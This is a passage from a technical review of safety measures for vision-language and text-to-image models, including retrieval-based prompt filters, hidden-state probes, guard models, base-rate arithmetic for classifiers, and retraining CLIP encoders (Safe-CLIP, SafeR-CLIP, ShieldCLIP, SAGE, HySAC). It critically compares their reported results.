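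Publishing the results of such a search is risky because, as Thiel noted, a public list of deleted links would lead people straight to the material. LAION withdrew the dataset, and 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that it later returned with thousands of links removed. Datasets for building safety classifiers can also contain abuse images. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported some in the dataset behind NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector.

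*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) trains a small network, called a learned projection, to adjust CLIP's text vectors. Training moves each prompt's vector closer to that of the most similar prompt with the same label, harmful or benign, and further from those of prompts with the other label.

The system stores the projected vectors of many labelled prompts. For a new prompt, it retrieves the 11 nearest harmful ones and the 11 nearest benign ones, and summarises each group's similarity to the prompt as one number. A second small network turns the two numbers into a safety score. Suppose a prompt's similarities to its three nearest harmful examples are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and those to its three nearest benign examples are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.45. The single nearest example is harmful, but the averages are 0.33 and 0.48, so the prompt is closer on average to the benign group. In the paper's example,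 a prompt about a man licking a woman's hair had an explicit concept as its nearest neighbour because of one word, but the system correctly treated the prompt as safe.

The system still generates an image for a flagged prompt, so users probing the filter get no clear refusal to learn from. It alters one patch of the image at a time, then blurs the patches whose alteration most reduces the image's similarity to the retrieved harmful examples. This comparison uses an ordinary CLIP image vector and text vectors that the projection has moved, so it works only if the projection has not moved them too far.

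On prompts designed to evade filters, the full system reduced the number of exposed body parts found by a nudity detector by 99.5%, compared with 71.2% for the old Stable Diffusion checker. In a test of the system's components, apparently on the same prompts, the reduction was 92.8% for the full system and 83.2% without the projection, which suggests that the projection helps. Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. The system flagged 98–99% of the prompts, but a version that blocked every flagged prompt reduced the count by only 74.5%. The paper also reports no false-alarm rate for harmless prompts. It shows that images generated from everyday captions still match them about as well as before, but such captions include few of the borderline cases where false alarms are most likely.

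### Monitors inside multimodal language models

A chatbot that accepts images already computes hidden states for every input, so a monitor can read those at almost no extra cost. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, used the hidden state of the last input token, just before the model starts to answer. If m is the average state and the columns of C are the main directions of variation, their probe computes

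$$s=w\cdot C^{\top}(h-m)+b$$

First reducing the state to a few directions leaves fewer weights to learn, which helps because there were only 200 harmful and 200 harmless inputs to train on.

In plots of these states for two Qwen models, harmful inputs were separate from harmless ones, but inputs with harmful pictures were closer to the harmless group than inputs with harmful text were. This agrees with Zou and colleagues' finding that pictures can make unsafe requests look safer.

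SafeSteer also uses the probe while the model writes. At each step, the model proposes several likely next tokens, the probe scores the hidden state each would produce, and the scores determine which one the model is likely to choose. Surprisingly, tokens that began a refusal scored as more harmful than tokens that began a harmful answer. The score seems to measure whether the model has recognised a harmful request rather than whether its own words are harmful. That would explain why choosing tokens by this score leads to refusals.

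The probe's usefulness varied widely between models. By itself, it lowered the rate of unsafe answers on MM-SafetyBench from 15.1% to 2.5% for Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 37.6% to 35.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 2.7% to 2.6% for Qwen3-VL. Adding a steering vector to the hidden states lowered the rates further, to 1.8%, 30.4% and 0.7% respectively. With both the probe and the steering vector, accuracy on a test of general visual skills fell from 57.5% to 52.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 31.0% to 27.6% for LLaVA-1.5, but rose for Qwen3-VL.

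The probe's main advantage is speed. Training it took about two minutes, and using it slowed Qwen2.5-VL's output by 5%, from 97.9 to 93.0 tokens per second. A defence that used separate language models to detect and rewrite harmful answers took 15 hours to train and cut the speed to 47.4 tokens per second.

The probe could partly be telling two datasets apart, because its harmless training inputs came from a test of visual skills and its harmful ones from a safety benchmark. Zeng and colleagues also got lower unsafe rates on two other safety datasets, which makes this less worrying. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues' experiments showed that a monitor of this kind also depends on what the model detects.

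### Guard models that reason over the image

A guard model is a language model that judges whether an input or output breaks a policy. It can take an image and a written policy and answer in words. In Qu and colleagues' test, GPT-4V, used as a guard model, had the best overall F1 score, at 0.71. A common combination of Q16 and NudeNet reached 0.67 on the categories it covers. Language models did not always do better, since LLaVA scored only 0.55 and Q16 beat LLaVA on violence, harassment and hate.

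GPT-4V's low score for hate came mostly from false alarms. It missed 14% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 43% of the safe images in that category, while Q16 missed 31% and wrongly flagged 17%. Which is better depends on whether missing hateful images or blocking safe ones does more harm. Neither flagged 58 of the hateful images, some of which showed neo-Nazi tattoos.

The difference in time and cost was much larger. GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and $20 to process 1,000 images. At that rate, five billion images would cost $100 million and take more than 450 years in a single stream of requests. Much better models have appeared since GPT-4V's release in 2023, so a current guard model would probably have a larger lead in accuracy and might cost less. It would still have to process every image again whenever the policy changed, whereas a new classifier can reuse the stored vectors.

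Guard models are easier to adapt than classifiers that read the embedding, because an operator can change the policy by rewriting the prompt. The wording of the prompt affects performance. GPT-4V's overall score was 0.61 when it used its own definition of "unsafe" and 0.68 or 0.71 with prompts that included the benchmark's definitions. A guard model can also give reasons for its verdict, though those reasons may not be what produced it. Q16 and the LAION classifier give only a score. The Stable Diffusion checker can identify the concept that triggered it, and a retrieval system can show the stored examples that a prompt resembled. These outputs are less informative than a written explanation, but they come directly from the calculation that made the decision.

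Qu and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both by fine-tuning LLaVA on their labelled images. The resulting open model, PerspectiveVision, identifies the category of harm and did better than the other classifiers on five further datasets. Older classifiers such as Q16 and NudeNet remain common in research, partly because researchers use them to score defences.

### How often a flag is right

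Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the items it flags if harm is rare. Write π for the share of items that are harmful, d for the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, and f for its false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Park and colleagues' classifier for harmful terms detected 94.5% of harmful terms and wrongly flagged 3.4% of harmless ones. If 1% of 100,000 items were harmful, a classifier with these rates would catch 945 of the 1,000 harmful items but also flag 3,366 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only about 22% of its 4,311 flags would be correct.

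Safety-adjacent content makes this worse. If it makes up a tenth of the harmless items and the classifier flags 27% of it, as it did in Park and colleagues' test, false alarms rise to about 5,700 and only 14% of flags are correct. These rates come from single words and short phrases, so they do not predict how a filter for images or full prompts would perform.

The share of flags that are correct is even lower when calculated from published rates for image classifiers. An earlier LAION network, which did not use CLIP, caught 96.45% of sexual images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the others. If 1% of images were sexual, about 11% of its flags would be correct. The final DALL·E 3 classifier caught 88.1% and wrongly flagged 10.4% on OpenAI's main test set, so about 8% of its flags would be correct under the same assumption.

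A cheap classifier is therefore more useful for choosing what to examine than for making the final decision. In the example with safety-adjacent items, it would pass about 6,650 of the 100,000 items to a guard model. At GPT-4V's old price, checking those would cost about $133, compared with $2,000 for checking everything. The guard model could correct many of the false alarms, but the 55 harmful items that the classifier missed would never reach it.

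## Retraining the encoder to move harmful inputs toward safe ones

Redirection means retraining CLIP until it gives a harmful caption or picture roughly the vector that the original CLIP gave a harmless counterpart. A search for a bloody street fight should then return an ordinary street scene, and an image generator that uses the retrained text encoder should draw one. Harmless inputs should keep their old vectors, so that existing systems can use the new encoder without further training. A classifier, by contrast, can block a harmful input but doesn't change its vector, so any input it misses reaches the image generator or chatbot with its harmful meaning intact. One drawback of redirection is that later components can no longer detect that a request was harmful, so a related method, HySAC, marks harmful inputs instead of hiding them.

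### The two training terms

Training starts with a trainable copy of CLIP, with text encoder $f$ and image encoder $g$, and a frozen copy, with corresponding encoders $f_0$ and $g_0$. Each training example has a safe caption $x$, its picture $y$, and unsafe versions of both, $x'$ and $y'$.

The cosine term pulls each vector $a_i$ in a batch of N towards its own target $b_i$:

$$C(a,b)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(a_i,b_i)$$

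For redirecting captions, a is f(x′), the trained encoder's embedding of the unsafe caption, and b is f₀(x), the frozen encoder's embedding of the safe one. Suppose the frozen encoder puts a safe caption at (1, 0) and its unsafe version at (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.6, so the pair contributes −0.6 to the sum. If training moves the unsafe caption to (0.96, 0.28), the contribution falls to −0.96.

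The contrastive term, $M(a,b)$, has the same form as the first half of CLIP's training loss, with a in place of the image vectors and b in place of the caption vectors. For redirecting captions, a is again f(x′), but b is g₀(y), so each unsafe caption has to match its safe picture better than it matches the other safe pictures. Most of the methods below also add the second half, which makes the same comparison from b to a.

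These terms alone would let the vectors of safe inputs drift. Training therefore also applies both terms to the safe captions, as C(f(x), f₀(x)) and M(f(x), g₀(y)), which keeps each caption's vector near its original position and near the original vector of its paired image. The image encoder is trained the same way, with text and image swapped.

ShieldCLIP needs both contrastive and cosine terms. When Poppi and colleagues replaced every contrastive term with a cosine term, unsafe captions never retrieved a harmful picture, but unsafe pictures always retrieved a harmful caption. Generated images were also much worse, with an FID of 80.3 instead of 17.8. A cosine term pulls a vector toward its target without taking other vectors into account. An image pulled toward both its own old vector and its caption's vector probably ends up between them, in the modality gap, where CLIP originally placed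 nothing.

### Safe-CLIP and its fixed pairs

Poppi and colleagues introduced this approach with Safe-CLIP. They built its training set, ViSU, by having a language model rewrite everyday captions from the COCO photograph collection into unsafe ones, which an image generator then illustrated. In training, each unsafe caption's target was its original caption.

The results depended heavily on the kind of input. With Safe-CLIP's text encoder, 3.6% of the images Stable Diffusion v1.4 generated from ViSU's unsafe captions were harmful, down from 26.2%. For I2P, whose prompts come from real users, the rate fell only from 35.7% to 22.2%. ViSU's test captions come from the same language model as its training captions, so they are a much easier test. Another possible reason for the weaker I2P result is that training adjusts the single output vector of each caption, while Stable Diffusion uses the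 token vectors.

Retrieval also improved, although the matching safe picture still rarely came first. Given an unsafe caption and a mixed pool of safe and unsafe pictures, Safe-CLIP ranked that picture first 8.0% of the time, compared with 2.0% for CLIP. In a later test by Poppi and colleagues, 51.4% of ViSU's unsafe captions still retrieved a harmful picture with Safe-CLIP, down from 90.9% with CLIP. When LLaVA used Safe-CLIP's image encoder to describe sexual images from the web, the share of descriptions that a language model rated unsafe fell from 62.6% to 26.7%.

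Poppi and colleagues present retraining the encoder as safer than a filter, which anyone running the software can switch off by editing the code. That advantage is limited for a public model, because the original CLIP encoder is freely available and a user can put it back.

On the measures chosen in the *Safe-CLIP* paper, retraining seemed to do little harm to performance on safe inputs. FID rose from 14.7 to 15.7, and matching safe pictures to their captions improved from 39.8% to 45.3%. But these captions also came from COCO, so Safe-CLIP had trained on very similar material. *SafeR-CLIP* reports a much larger loss on 11 image classification datasets that the encoder had not been specifically trained for. Average accuracy fell from 74.3% for CLIP to 52.2% for Safe-CLIP.

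Redirection caused only part of that loss. A version of CLIP trained on ViSU's safe pairs alone, with no redirection, scored 67.3%, so about 7 points of the loss came from further training on everyday captions and the other 15 from redirection.

### Redirecting to the nearest safe alternative

*SafeR-CLIP* attributes much of the damage to the choice of targets. ViSU pairs a caption about a gun on a table next to a child with one about a cake on a table next to some fruit, and a man robbing a cash register with a snowboarder in mid-air. Moving the robbery to the snowboarder requires a large change that has little to do with removing harm. The contrastive term adds to the damage by treating every other safe picture in the batch as a wrong answer, including pictures that would be better replacements.

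The SafeR-CLIP method therefore chooses a new target for each unsafe caption, the safe caption that the frozen encoder places closest to it:

$$\hat{x}_i=\arg\max_{x_j}\cos\bigl(f_0(x'_i),f_0(x_j)\bigr)$$

For the gun next to a child, this finds a caption about a child at a table with food. The chosen caption's picture ŷ becomes the target for the unsafe picture. Training starts with the unsafe captions closest to their safe counterparts and adds the harder ones over the next two epochs.

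SafeR-CLIP also replaces the contrastive redirection term with one that has a single wrong answer. For an unsafe picture it is

$$\log\Bigl(1+e^{\cos(g(y'),\,f_0(x'))-\cos(g(y'),\,f_0(\hat{x}))}\Bigr)$$

The loss is large when the picture is more similar to its unsafe caption than to the chosen safe one. If those similarities are 0.30 and 0.20, the loss is 0.74. If training changes them to 0.10 and 0.30, the loss falls to 0.60. Other safe captions do not appear in the formula, so training no longer pushes the picture away from them.

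These changes raised average classification accuracy from 52.2% to 60.2%, recovering 8 of the 22 points lost. SafeR-CLIP is still 7 points below the version trained on safe pairs alone, so nearer targets reduce the accuracy loss caused by redirection by about half.

SafeR-CLIP's changes barely improved the safety of image generation over Safe-CLIP. In the paper's own test on I2P, the harmful rate was 16.0%, compared with 16.1% for Safe-CLIP and 37.1% for the original model. Retrieval improved much more, especially on NSFWCaps, a new set of 1,000 pairs whose unsafe captions change only the harmful detail. On this set, searching with an unsafe caption returned the matching safe picture 79.5% of the time, up from 35.4% for Safe-CLIP. NSFWCaps suits the method because its builders kept only pairs with very similar captions, so the nearest safe caption is usually the right one.

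Other retrieval results are less consistent. In *SafeR-CLIP*, sexual images from the NudeNet collection retrieved an unsafe caption 94.1% of the time with unmodified CLIP and 10.7% of the time after retraining. When Poppi and colleagues ran a test with images from the same collection, the rates were 65.6% for unmodified CLIP and a slightly worse 70.3% for SafeR-CLIP. Unmodified CLIP's rate differed widely between the two tests, so the pools of captions must have differed a good deal. A single retrieval score is therefore weak evidence that an encoder is safe.

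### Separate labels for image and text in ShieldCLIP

Both methods treat everything in the unsafe half of ViSU as unsafe. But when Poppi and colleagues had people check 1,000 examples, the reviewers judged 89.6% of the captions unsafe and only 73.2% of the pictures. A caption about fraud, for example, may produce a picture of an ordinary office, and redirecting that picture teaches the encoder to treat pictures of offices as harmful.

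ShieldCLIP, which Poppi and colleagues presented in September 2026, separately labels each generated caption and picture in its training set, ViSUv2. A language model labels the captions. A picture counts as safe only if both the nudity detector NudeNet and the broader classifier Q16 classify it as harmless. In 47.7% of the generated pairs, the caption, the picture or both were safe, and earlier training would have redirected these safe items anyway.

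The labels determine which terms apply. In the table, x′ and y′ are the generated caption and picture, which may now be safe or unsafe, and x and y are the real pair they came from.

| Generated caption | Generated picture | Share of pairs | Training terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% | $C(f(x'),f_0(x'))+C(g(y'),g_0(y'))+M(f(x'),g_0(y'))+M(g(y'),f_0(x'))$ |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% | $C(f(x'),f_0(x'))+C(g(y'),g_0(y))+M(g(y'),f_0(x'))$ |
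| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% | $C(f(x'),f_0(x))+C(g(y'),g_0(y'))+M(f(x'),g_0(y'))$ |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% | $C(f(x'),f_0(x))+C(g(y'),g_0(y))+M(f(x'),g(y'))$ |

The cosine terms keep a safe element at its old position and move an unsafe one to the old position of its real counterpart. The contrastive terms keep two safe elements matched as before. In a mixed pair, they also move the unsafe element towards its safe partner, whose vector is fixed because it comes from the frozen encoder. If both elements are unsafe, the contrastive term uses trainable encoders for both, so the caption and picture keep matching as they move. Real pairs always get the preservation terms. The contrastive terms for mixed and doubly unsafe pairs have a weight of 0.25, and all other terms have a weight of 0.1.

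With ShieldCLIP as its text encoder, Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced harmful images on I2P 3.5% of the time, compared with 38.1% for the original encoder, 21.8% for Safe-CLIP and 16.8% for SafeR-CLIP. DES, a method by Ahn and Jung that retrains only the text encoder, reached 3.9%. ShieldCLIP also roughly matched or beat DES on stored adversarial prompts, and when scored by a classifier not used to label the training data. ShieldCLIP's lead over DES was larger with the newer generator SDXL (4.6% against 16.3%), but that comparison is unfair to DES because SDXL has two text encoders, and the only available DES version of one of them covers sexual content alone.

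ViSUv2 is a new dataset as well as a new set of labels, so Poppi and colleagues trained both methods on both datasets. These are the harmful rates on I2P:

| Method | Trained on ViSU | Trained on ViSUv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 21.8% | 8.1% |
| ShieldCLIP | 7.4% | 3.5% |

Either change alone removes most of the harmful images that Safe-CLIP left, and both together remove more. The labels account for part of ShieldCLIP's advantage. When training treated every generated element as unsafe but was otherwise unchanged, the rate on I2P rose from 3.5% to 6.7%.

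It isn't obvious why protecting safe inputs should make unsafe ones safer. One possibility is that ViSUv2's safe generated elements help the encoder learn the boundary between safe and harmful content. These elements came from attempts to depict harmful concepts, so many of them probably resemble harmful content more closely than ordinary COCO photographs do. Keeping them in place while moving nearby harmful elements gives the encoder the kind of close comparison that Park and colleagues found missing from classifiers trained on unrelated harmless terms. However, the original argument for the labels was that they prevent needless damage to harmless content, and the experiments that removed the labels measured only harmful rates.

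ShieldCLIP appears to lose less accuracy overall than earlier methods. Its average accuracy on six classification datasets was 1.7 points below CLIP's, compared with 3.2 points for SafeR-CLIP and 6.8 for Safe-CLIP. These datasets are on the whole easier than the 11 in *SafeR-CLIP*, which include sketches and deliberately difficult photographs. The loss was also uneven, and on Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 79.5%.

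Image quality declined somewhat more, with FID for everyday captions rising from 14.7 to 17.8. The trade-off depends on the weights given to preservation and redirection. With more weight on preservation, FID was 15.1, but 18.9% of unsafe captions in ViSUv2 retrieved a harmful picture, compared with 3.5% for the chosen version. With more weight on redirection, the retrieval rate was 1.5% and FID was 19.6.

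Twenty people also compared images from ShieldCLIP with images from three rival methods. ShieldCLIP received about 88–90% of the preferences for safety and 74–78% for keeping the harmless content of the prompt. All the prompts were unsafe, so the comparison doesn't show how well the encoder handles ordinary requests.

### What the usual measures miss

Developers normally use two scores to check how a generator handles ordinary requests. FID measures only how far the generated images are from real photographs, without using the prompts. CLIPScore measures the similarity between each image and its prompt in CLIP's space, which poorly represents the number of objects and which colour belongs to which object. A generator could therefore draw two vases instead of three, or give a bird's beak the wrong colour, with almost no effect on either score.

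Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues argued in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (July 2026) that such errors are common after safety training. Several of them had also worked on SafeR-CLIP, so they were partly criticising their own method. They used TIFA, a test with 4,081 prompts and about six questions per prompt. For a prompt describing a small blue book on a large red book, the questions would cover the objects and their sizes, colours and positions. A multimodal language model answers the questions from the generated image, and the score is the percentage of correct answers.

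| Text encoder for Stable Diffusion v1.4 | TIFA (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3 | 17.23 | 26.5 |
| DES | 71.6 | 16.23 | 25.5 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.7 | 32.31 | 22.4 |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 33.40 | 22.3 |

DES is the clearest case of a drop in TIFA score that FID and CLIPScore largely don't reflect. Its FID was better than the original model's and its CLIPScore was only slightly lower, but its TIFA score fell by 4.7 points. For questions about food, TIFA fell from 84.1 to 71.1, while CLIPScore for those images was about the same as in other categories.

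The criticism applies less to Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP, because the usual scores also show a problem. Their FID values here are about twice the original model's, whereas Poppi and colleagues measured a rise of only one point for Safe-CLIP. Yousaf and colleagues trained Safe-CLIP with the settings from *SafeR-CLIP*, so their version may be worse than the published one.

### Semantic collapse

Yousaf and colleagues attribute the lost detail to two changes in how the text encoder arranges harmless prompts, which they call semantic collapse. One is that the prompts move closer together. If $z_i$ is the vector of prompt i, scaled to length 1, and $\bar{z}$ is the average of B such vectors, the embedding spread is

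$$S=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|z_i-\bar{z}\|^2=1-\|\bar{z}\|^2$$

The second form holds because all the vectors have length 1. Two prompts at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a mean of (0.5, 0.5), so their spread is 0.5. If training moves them to 60° apart, the spread falls to 0.25. The spread ratio is the spread after safety training divided by the spread before it, or 0.5 here. For DES it was 0.80.

The other change is that prompts get new neighbours. For each prompt, take the K nearest prompts before training and the K nearest afterwards. The neighbourhood overlap is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

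$$J_i=\frac{|\mathcal{N}_i^{\text{before}}\cap\mathcal{N}_i^{\text{after}}|}{|\mathcal{N}_i^{\text{before}}\cup\mathcal{N}_i^{\text{after}}|}$$

With K = 5, keeping four neighbours gives 4/6, or 0.67, and keeping three gives 3/7, or 0.43. DES averaged 0.52, which is between the two. For example, a prompt for three golden retrievers might end up closer to a prompt about a cat than to one about two golden retrievers.

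The TIFA categories that were more compressed or more scrambled lost more detail under DES. The drop in score had a correlation of −0.86 with the spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbourhood overlap. Food had the lowest spread ratio, at 0.68. The pattern is similar between methods. AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts, had a spread ratio of about 0.72 and a TIFA score of 63.1.

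The correlations don't establish that the compression itself causes the errors. They are based on only eleven categories from one model, and a couple of extreme categories, such as food, can produce much of a high correlation. Anything that disturbs the encoder more in some categories than in others would also probably affect the spread, the neighbourhoods and the images together.

### SAGE

Yousaf and colleagues' remedy, SAGE, keeps DES's training and adds two terms that protect the arrangement of harmless prompts. DES moves unsafe prompts to preset safe vectors and the word "nudity" to a neutral one. It also constrains each harmless prompt to stay near its old vector, but it applies this constraint to each prompt separately, so small moves that satisfy it can still change which prompts are neighbours.

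One new term penalises any loss of spread relative to the frozen encoder:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spread}}=\max(0,\;S_{\text{frozen}}-S_{\text{trainable}})$$

The penalty is 0 if the spread stays the same or grows, so the encoder can still rearrange prompts to improve safety. When growth was also penalised, 2.4% of attacks succeeded instead of 1.1%.

The other term preserves similarities between neighbours. For every prompt, SAGE takes the 15 nearest prompts in the same training batch according to the frozen encoder, and compares the cosine similarities of these pairs before and after the change. If ŝ denotes the similarities after rescaling them to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and P is the set of pairs, the term is

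$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}=1-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\hat{s}_{\text{trainable}}(i,j)\,\hat{s}_{\text{frozen}}(i,j)$$

The average of these products is the ordinary correlation between the old and new similarities. The loss is therefore 0 when the pairs keep their relative similarities, even if all the similarities rise or fall somewhat.

Restoring the old neighbourhoods can also restore some of the harm, because even harmless prompts can have a component along the nudity direction. SAGE therefore adds the vector for "nudity" to each new embedding before computing the similarities. In a smaller test, removing this step raised the average attack success rate from 1.1% to 4.3%.

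SAGE reached a TIFA score of 75.4, recovering 3.8 of the 4.7 points that DES had lost. Its food score was 83.5, close to the original model's 84.1. Across five sets of prompts meant to produce nudity, the success rate was 1.2%, compared with 67.6% for the original model and 1.0% for DES. SAGE also preserved more detail than DES on a test with 100 long prompts, scoring 53.0 compared with 44.5. The original model scored 56.1.

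These results support the view that the arrangement of harmless prompts matters, but they fit the details of the explanation less well.

| Added to DES | TIFA | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| Spread term | 74.5 | 1.1% |
| Neighbour term | 76.0 | 1.7% |
| Both (SAGE) | 75.4 | 1.2% |

The neighbour term alone nearly restored the original score of 76.3, and adding the spread term lowered the score slightly. Yet SAGE's average neighbourhood overlap was only 0.63, not far above DES's 0.52. With five neighbours per prompt, that would mean keeping roughly 3.9 of them instead of 3.4. Either a small improvement in the right neighbourhoods is enough, or the new terms help partly by keeping the encoder closer to its original state in general. Training DES with more weight on its existing preservation term would help distinguish between these explanations.

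SAGE therefore answers the criticism for one generator and one kind of harm. Its main version was trained only on sexual prompts, and the attack rates cover only nudity. A version that also covered violence and illegal activity reduced the average harmful rate on six other I2P categories to 1.4%, compared with 2.2% for DES. But its CLIPScore fell to 24.9, barely above DES's 24.7, and Yousaf and colleagues give no TIFA score for it. On Stable Diffusion v2.1, SAGE lost 3.4 TIFA points, and 12.2% of attacks still succeeded.

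It remains unclear how ShieldCLIP would do on such a test. Poppi and colleagues cite the criticism, but they measured image quality on everyday captions with FID and CLIP similarity, the kind of scores that failed to show the damage in DES. ShieldCLIP's contrastive terms compare inputs with one another, which might protect some of the arrangement. But Safe-CLIP also has contrastive preservation terms, and its TIFA score was the lowest in the table. The drop on Food-101 is another reason to test ShieldCLIP this way, since DES lost the most detail on food.

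## Retraining the encoder to mark harmful content instead of hiding it

An encoder that treats violent pictures as ordinary street scenes is of little use to a moderator looking for violent ones. In *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025) therefore kept harmful content recognisable, an approach they call awareness, as opposed to unlearning. Their encoder, HySAC, places harmless content near the centre of a curved space and harmful content further out. Software can measure this distance, then block the input, look for a safe alternative or return what the user asked for.

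Maljkovic and colleagues compared how well three encoders separate safe and unsafe prompts. They examined the five nearest neighbours of each of 23,172 prompts, about half of them unsafe. On average, 91% of the neighbours had the same label as the prompt in HySAC, 78% in CLIP and 60% in Safe-CLIP. A random arrangement would give about 50%, so Safe-CLIP had removed much of the information that a later filter would need.

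### Distance and cones in hyperbolic space

HySAC's space is hyperbolic, so it has much more room far from the centre than flat space does. A circle with a radius of 10 has a circumference of about 63 in a flat plane, but about 69,000 in a hyperbolic plane with a curvature of −1. This suits hierarchies, because the number of branches in a tree also multiplies from one level to the next.

Each point p has ordinary coordinates $\tilde p$ and one extra coordinate, $p_0=\sqrt{1/\kappa+\|\tilde p\|^2}$, where κ sets how strongly the space curves. The Lorentz distance between two points is

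$$d(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}\,\operatorname{arcosh}\bigl(\kappa\,(p_0q_0-\tilde p\cdot\tilde q)\bigr)$$

where arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. Suppose κ = 1 and two points each lie 5 units from the origin, in directions at right angles. In flat space they would be 7.1 units apart. Here $p_0$ and $q_0$ are both about 74.2 and $\tilde p\cdot\tilde q$ is 0, so the distance is arcosh(5,507), or about 9.3. That is almost as long as the 10-unit route through the origin, much as the path between two branches of a tree leads back through the trunk.

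General concepts belong near the origin and specific ones further out. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models*, give the example of "a dog", which entails the more specific "a dog running on grass". To represent this relation, each point q has an entailment cone, a region that starts at q and opens away from the origin. Everything that q entails should lie inside it. In HySAC, the angle between the cone's axis and its edge is

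$$\omega(q)=\arcsin\frac{0.2}{\sqrt\kappa\,\|\tilde q\|}$$

With κ = 1, this is 30° for a point with $\|\tilde q\|=0.4$ and 11.5° for one with $\|\tilde q\|=1$, so general concepts have wider cones. If φ is the angle at q between the cone's axis and the line to a more specific point, the training penalty is

$$\max(0,\;\varphi-\omega(q))$$

A point at 40° from the axis of a 30° cone incurs a penalty of 10°, and a point inside the cone incurs none. Any point inside the cone is also further from the origin than q.

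### The order that training imposes

HySAC starts from CLIP and trains on ViSU's matched pairs. Its cone penalties arrange each set of four items in a chain, in which each item should lie inside the cone of the one before:

safe text → safe image → unsafe text → unsafe image

Text comes before its image because a caption could describe many different pictures. Safe items come before unsafe ones because Poppi and colleagues treat harmful content as a more specific case of harmless content.

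The training also includes contrastive terms, which use Lorentz distance instead of cosine similarity. They match safe captions with safe pictures and unsafe captions with unsafe pictures. They also match each unsafe item with the safe caption or picture of the same scene, which should keep the safe and unsafe versions of a scene in similar directions.

After training, the distances from the origin formed four separate peaks in the intended order. CLIP and Safe-CLIP showed no such separation. MERU, an earlier hyperbolic model, separated text from images but not safe content from unsafe content.

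### Moving a query towards the origin

To find a safe alternative to an unsafe query, the system moves the query toward the origin without changing its direction. It stops at a target distance calculated from the average distance of safe content. For example, an unsafe query at (0.36, 0.48) is 0.6 from the origin, and moving it to a distance of 0.5 puts it at (0.30, 0.40). The system then returns the item nearest to the new point. With a target further out, the same procedure retrieves unsafe content.

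The table shows how often the correct item came first on ViSU's test set.

| Query | Correct item | Items searched | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | HySAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe text | Its image | Safe | 36.8% | 45.9% | 49.8% |
| Unsafe text | Matching safe image | Safe and unsafe | 2.0% | 8.0% | 30.5% |
| Unsafe image | Matching safe text | Safe and unsafe | 4.6% | 19.1% | 42.1% |
| Unsafe text | Its unsafe image | Unsafe | 73.1% | 58.0% | 81.4% |
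| Unsafe text | Its unsafe image | Safe and unsafe | 68.4% | 47.7% | 81.1% |

The result depends on the safety ordering. Without the penalty that puts unsafe text inside the safe image's cone, the rate for unsafe text fell from 30.5% to 1.4%, although retrieval with safe queries improved slightly. Hyperbolic space alone did little, since training there with Safe-CLIP's own terms gave a rate of only 5.1%.

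The method is also sensitive to cone width. When Poppi and colleagues multiplied the permitted angle by 1.25, the rate fell to 20.1% for unsafe text, and from 42.1% to 3.6% for unsafe images.

The later ShieldCLIP paper, by Poppi and colleagues, reports a less favourable result for images. In its test on ViSU, HySAC's top result was harmful for 18.7% of unsafe texts and 74.9% of unsafe images. The image figure conflicts with the original HySAC paper, where 42.1% of unsafe images retrieved the matching safe text, so at most 57.9% could have retrieved something harmful. Tobia Poppi was a lead author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference. The later test may have moved the image queries by a different distance, or not at all.

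HySAC also did well with real images. Given sexual images from the NudeNet collection, it retrieved a safe caption 84.4% of the time, compared with 75.2% for Safe-CLIP and 33.3% for CLIP. But these images have no matching safe captions, so the test can't measure whether the retrieved captions were relevant.

### Distance as a harm detector

Distance from the origin also works as a classifier, and a distance cut-off doesn't require violence, fraud and nudity to lie in the same direction. Poppi and colleagues tested this classifier on 1,000 NudeNet images, all unsafe, and on a set of 237 safe and 205 unsafe images.

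| Cut-off | NudeNet images caught | Accuracy on mixed set | False alarms | Missed unsafe images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 99.5% | 59.7% | 43.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.53 | 89.2% | 78.5% | 16.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.54 | 59.6% | 75.4% | 3.6% | 23.1% |

Changing the cut-off by 0.02 turns a classifier that flags far too much into one that misses much of the harm. The paper's main comparison reports an accuracy for HySAC of 99.5% on NudeNet and 78.9% on the mixed set, but no single cut-off achieved both. The first figure matches a cut-off of 0.52 and the second 0.53.

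In the same comparison, LAION's CLIP-based classifier was slightly less accurate than HySAC on the mixed set, at 76.9%, but its false-alarm rate was only 0.1%, compared with HySAC's 16.5%. The true gap is probably wider, because these rates seem to be percentages of all 442 images, not just the safe ones. At a cut-off of 0.51, HySAC's false-alarm rate was 53.6%, exactly the share of safe images in the whole set. If the rates were calculated this way, 16.5% means that HySAC flagged about 31% of the safe images. None of the safe photographs showed people, which should have made them easier to tell from nudity and violence.

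The LAION classifier's accuracy also looks wrong. With 0.1% false alarms and 11.0% missed images, it should be at least 88.9%, well above HySAC's.

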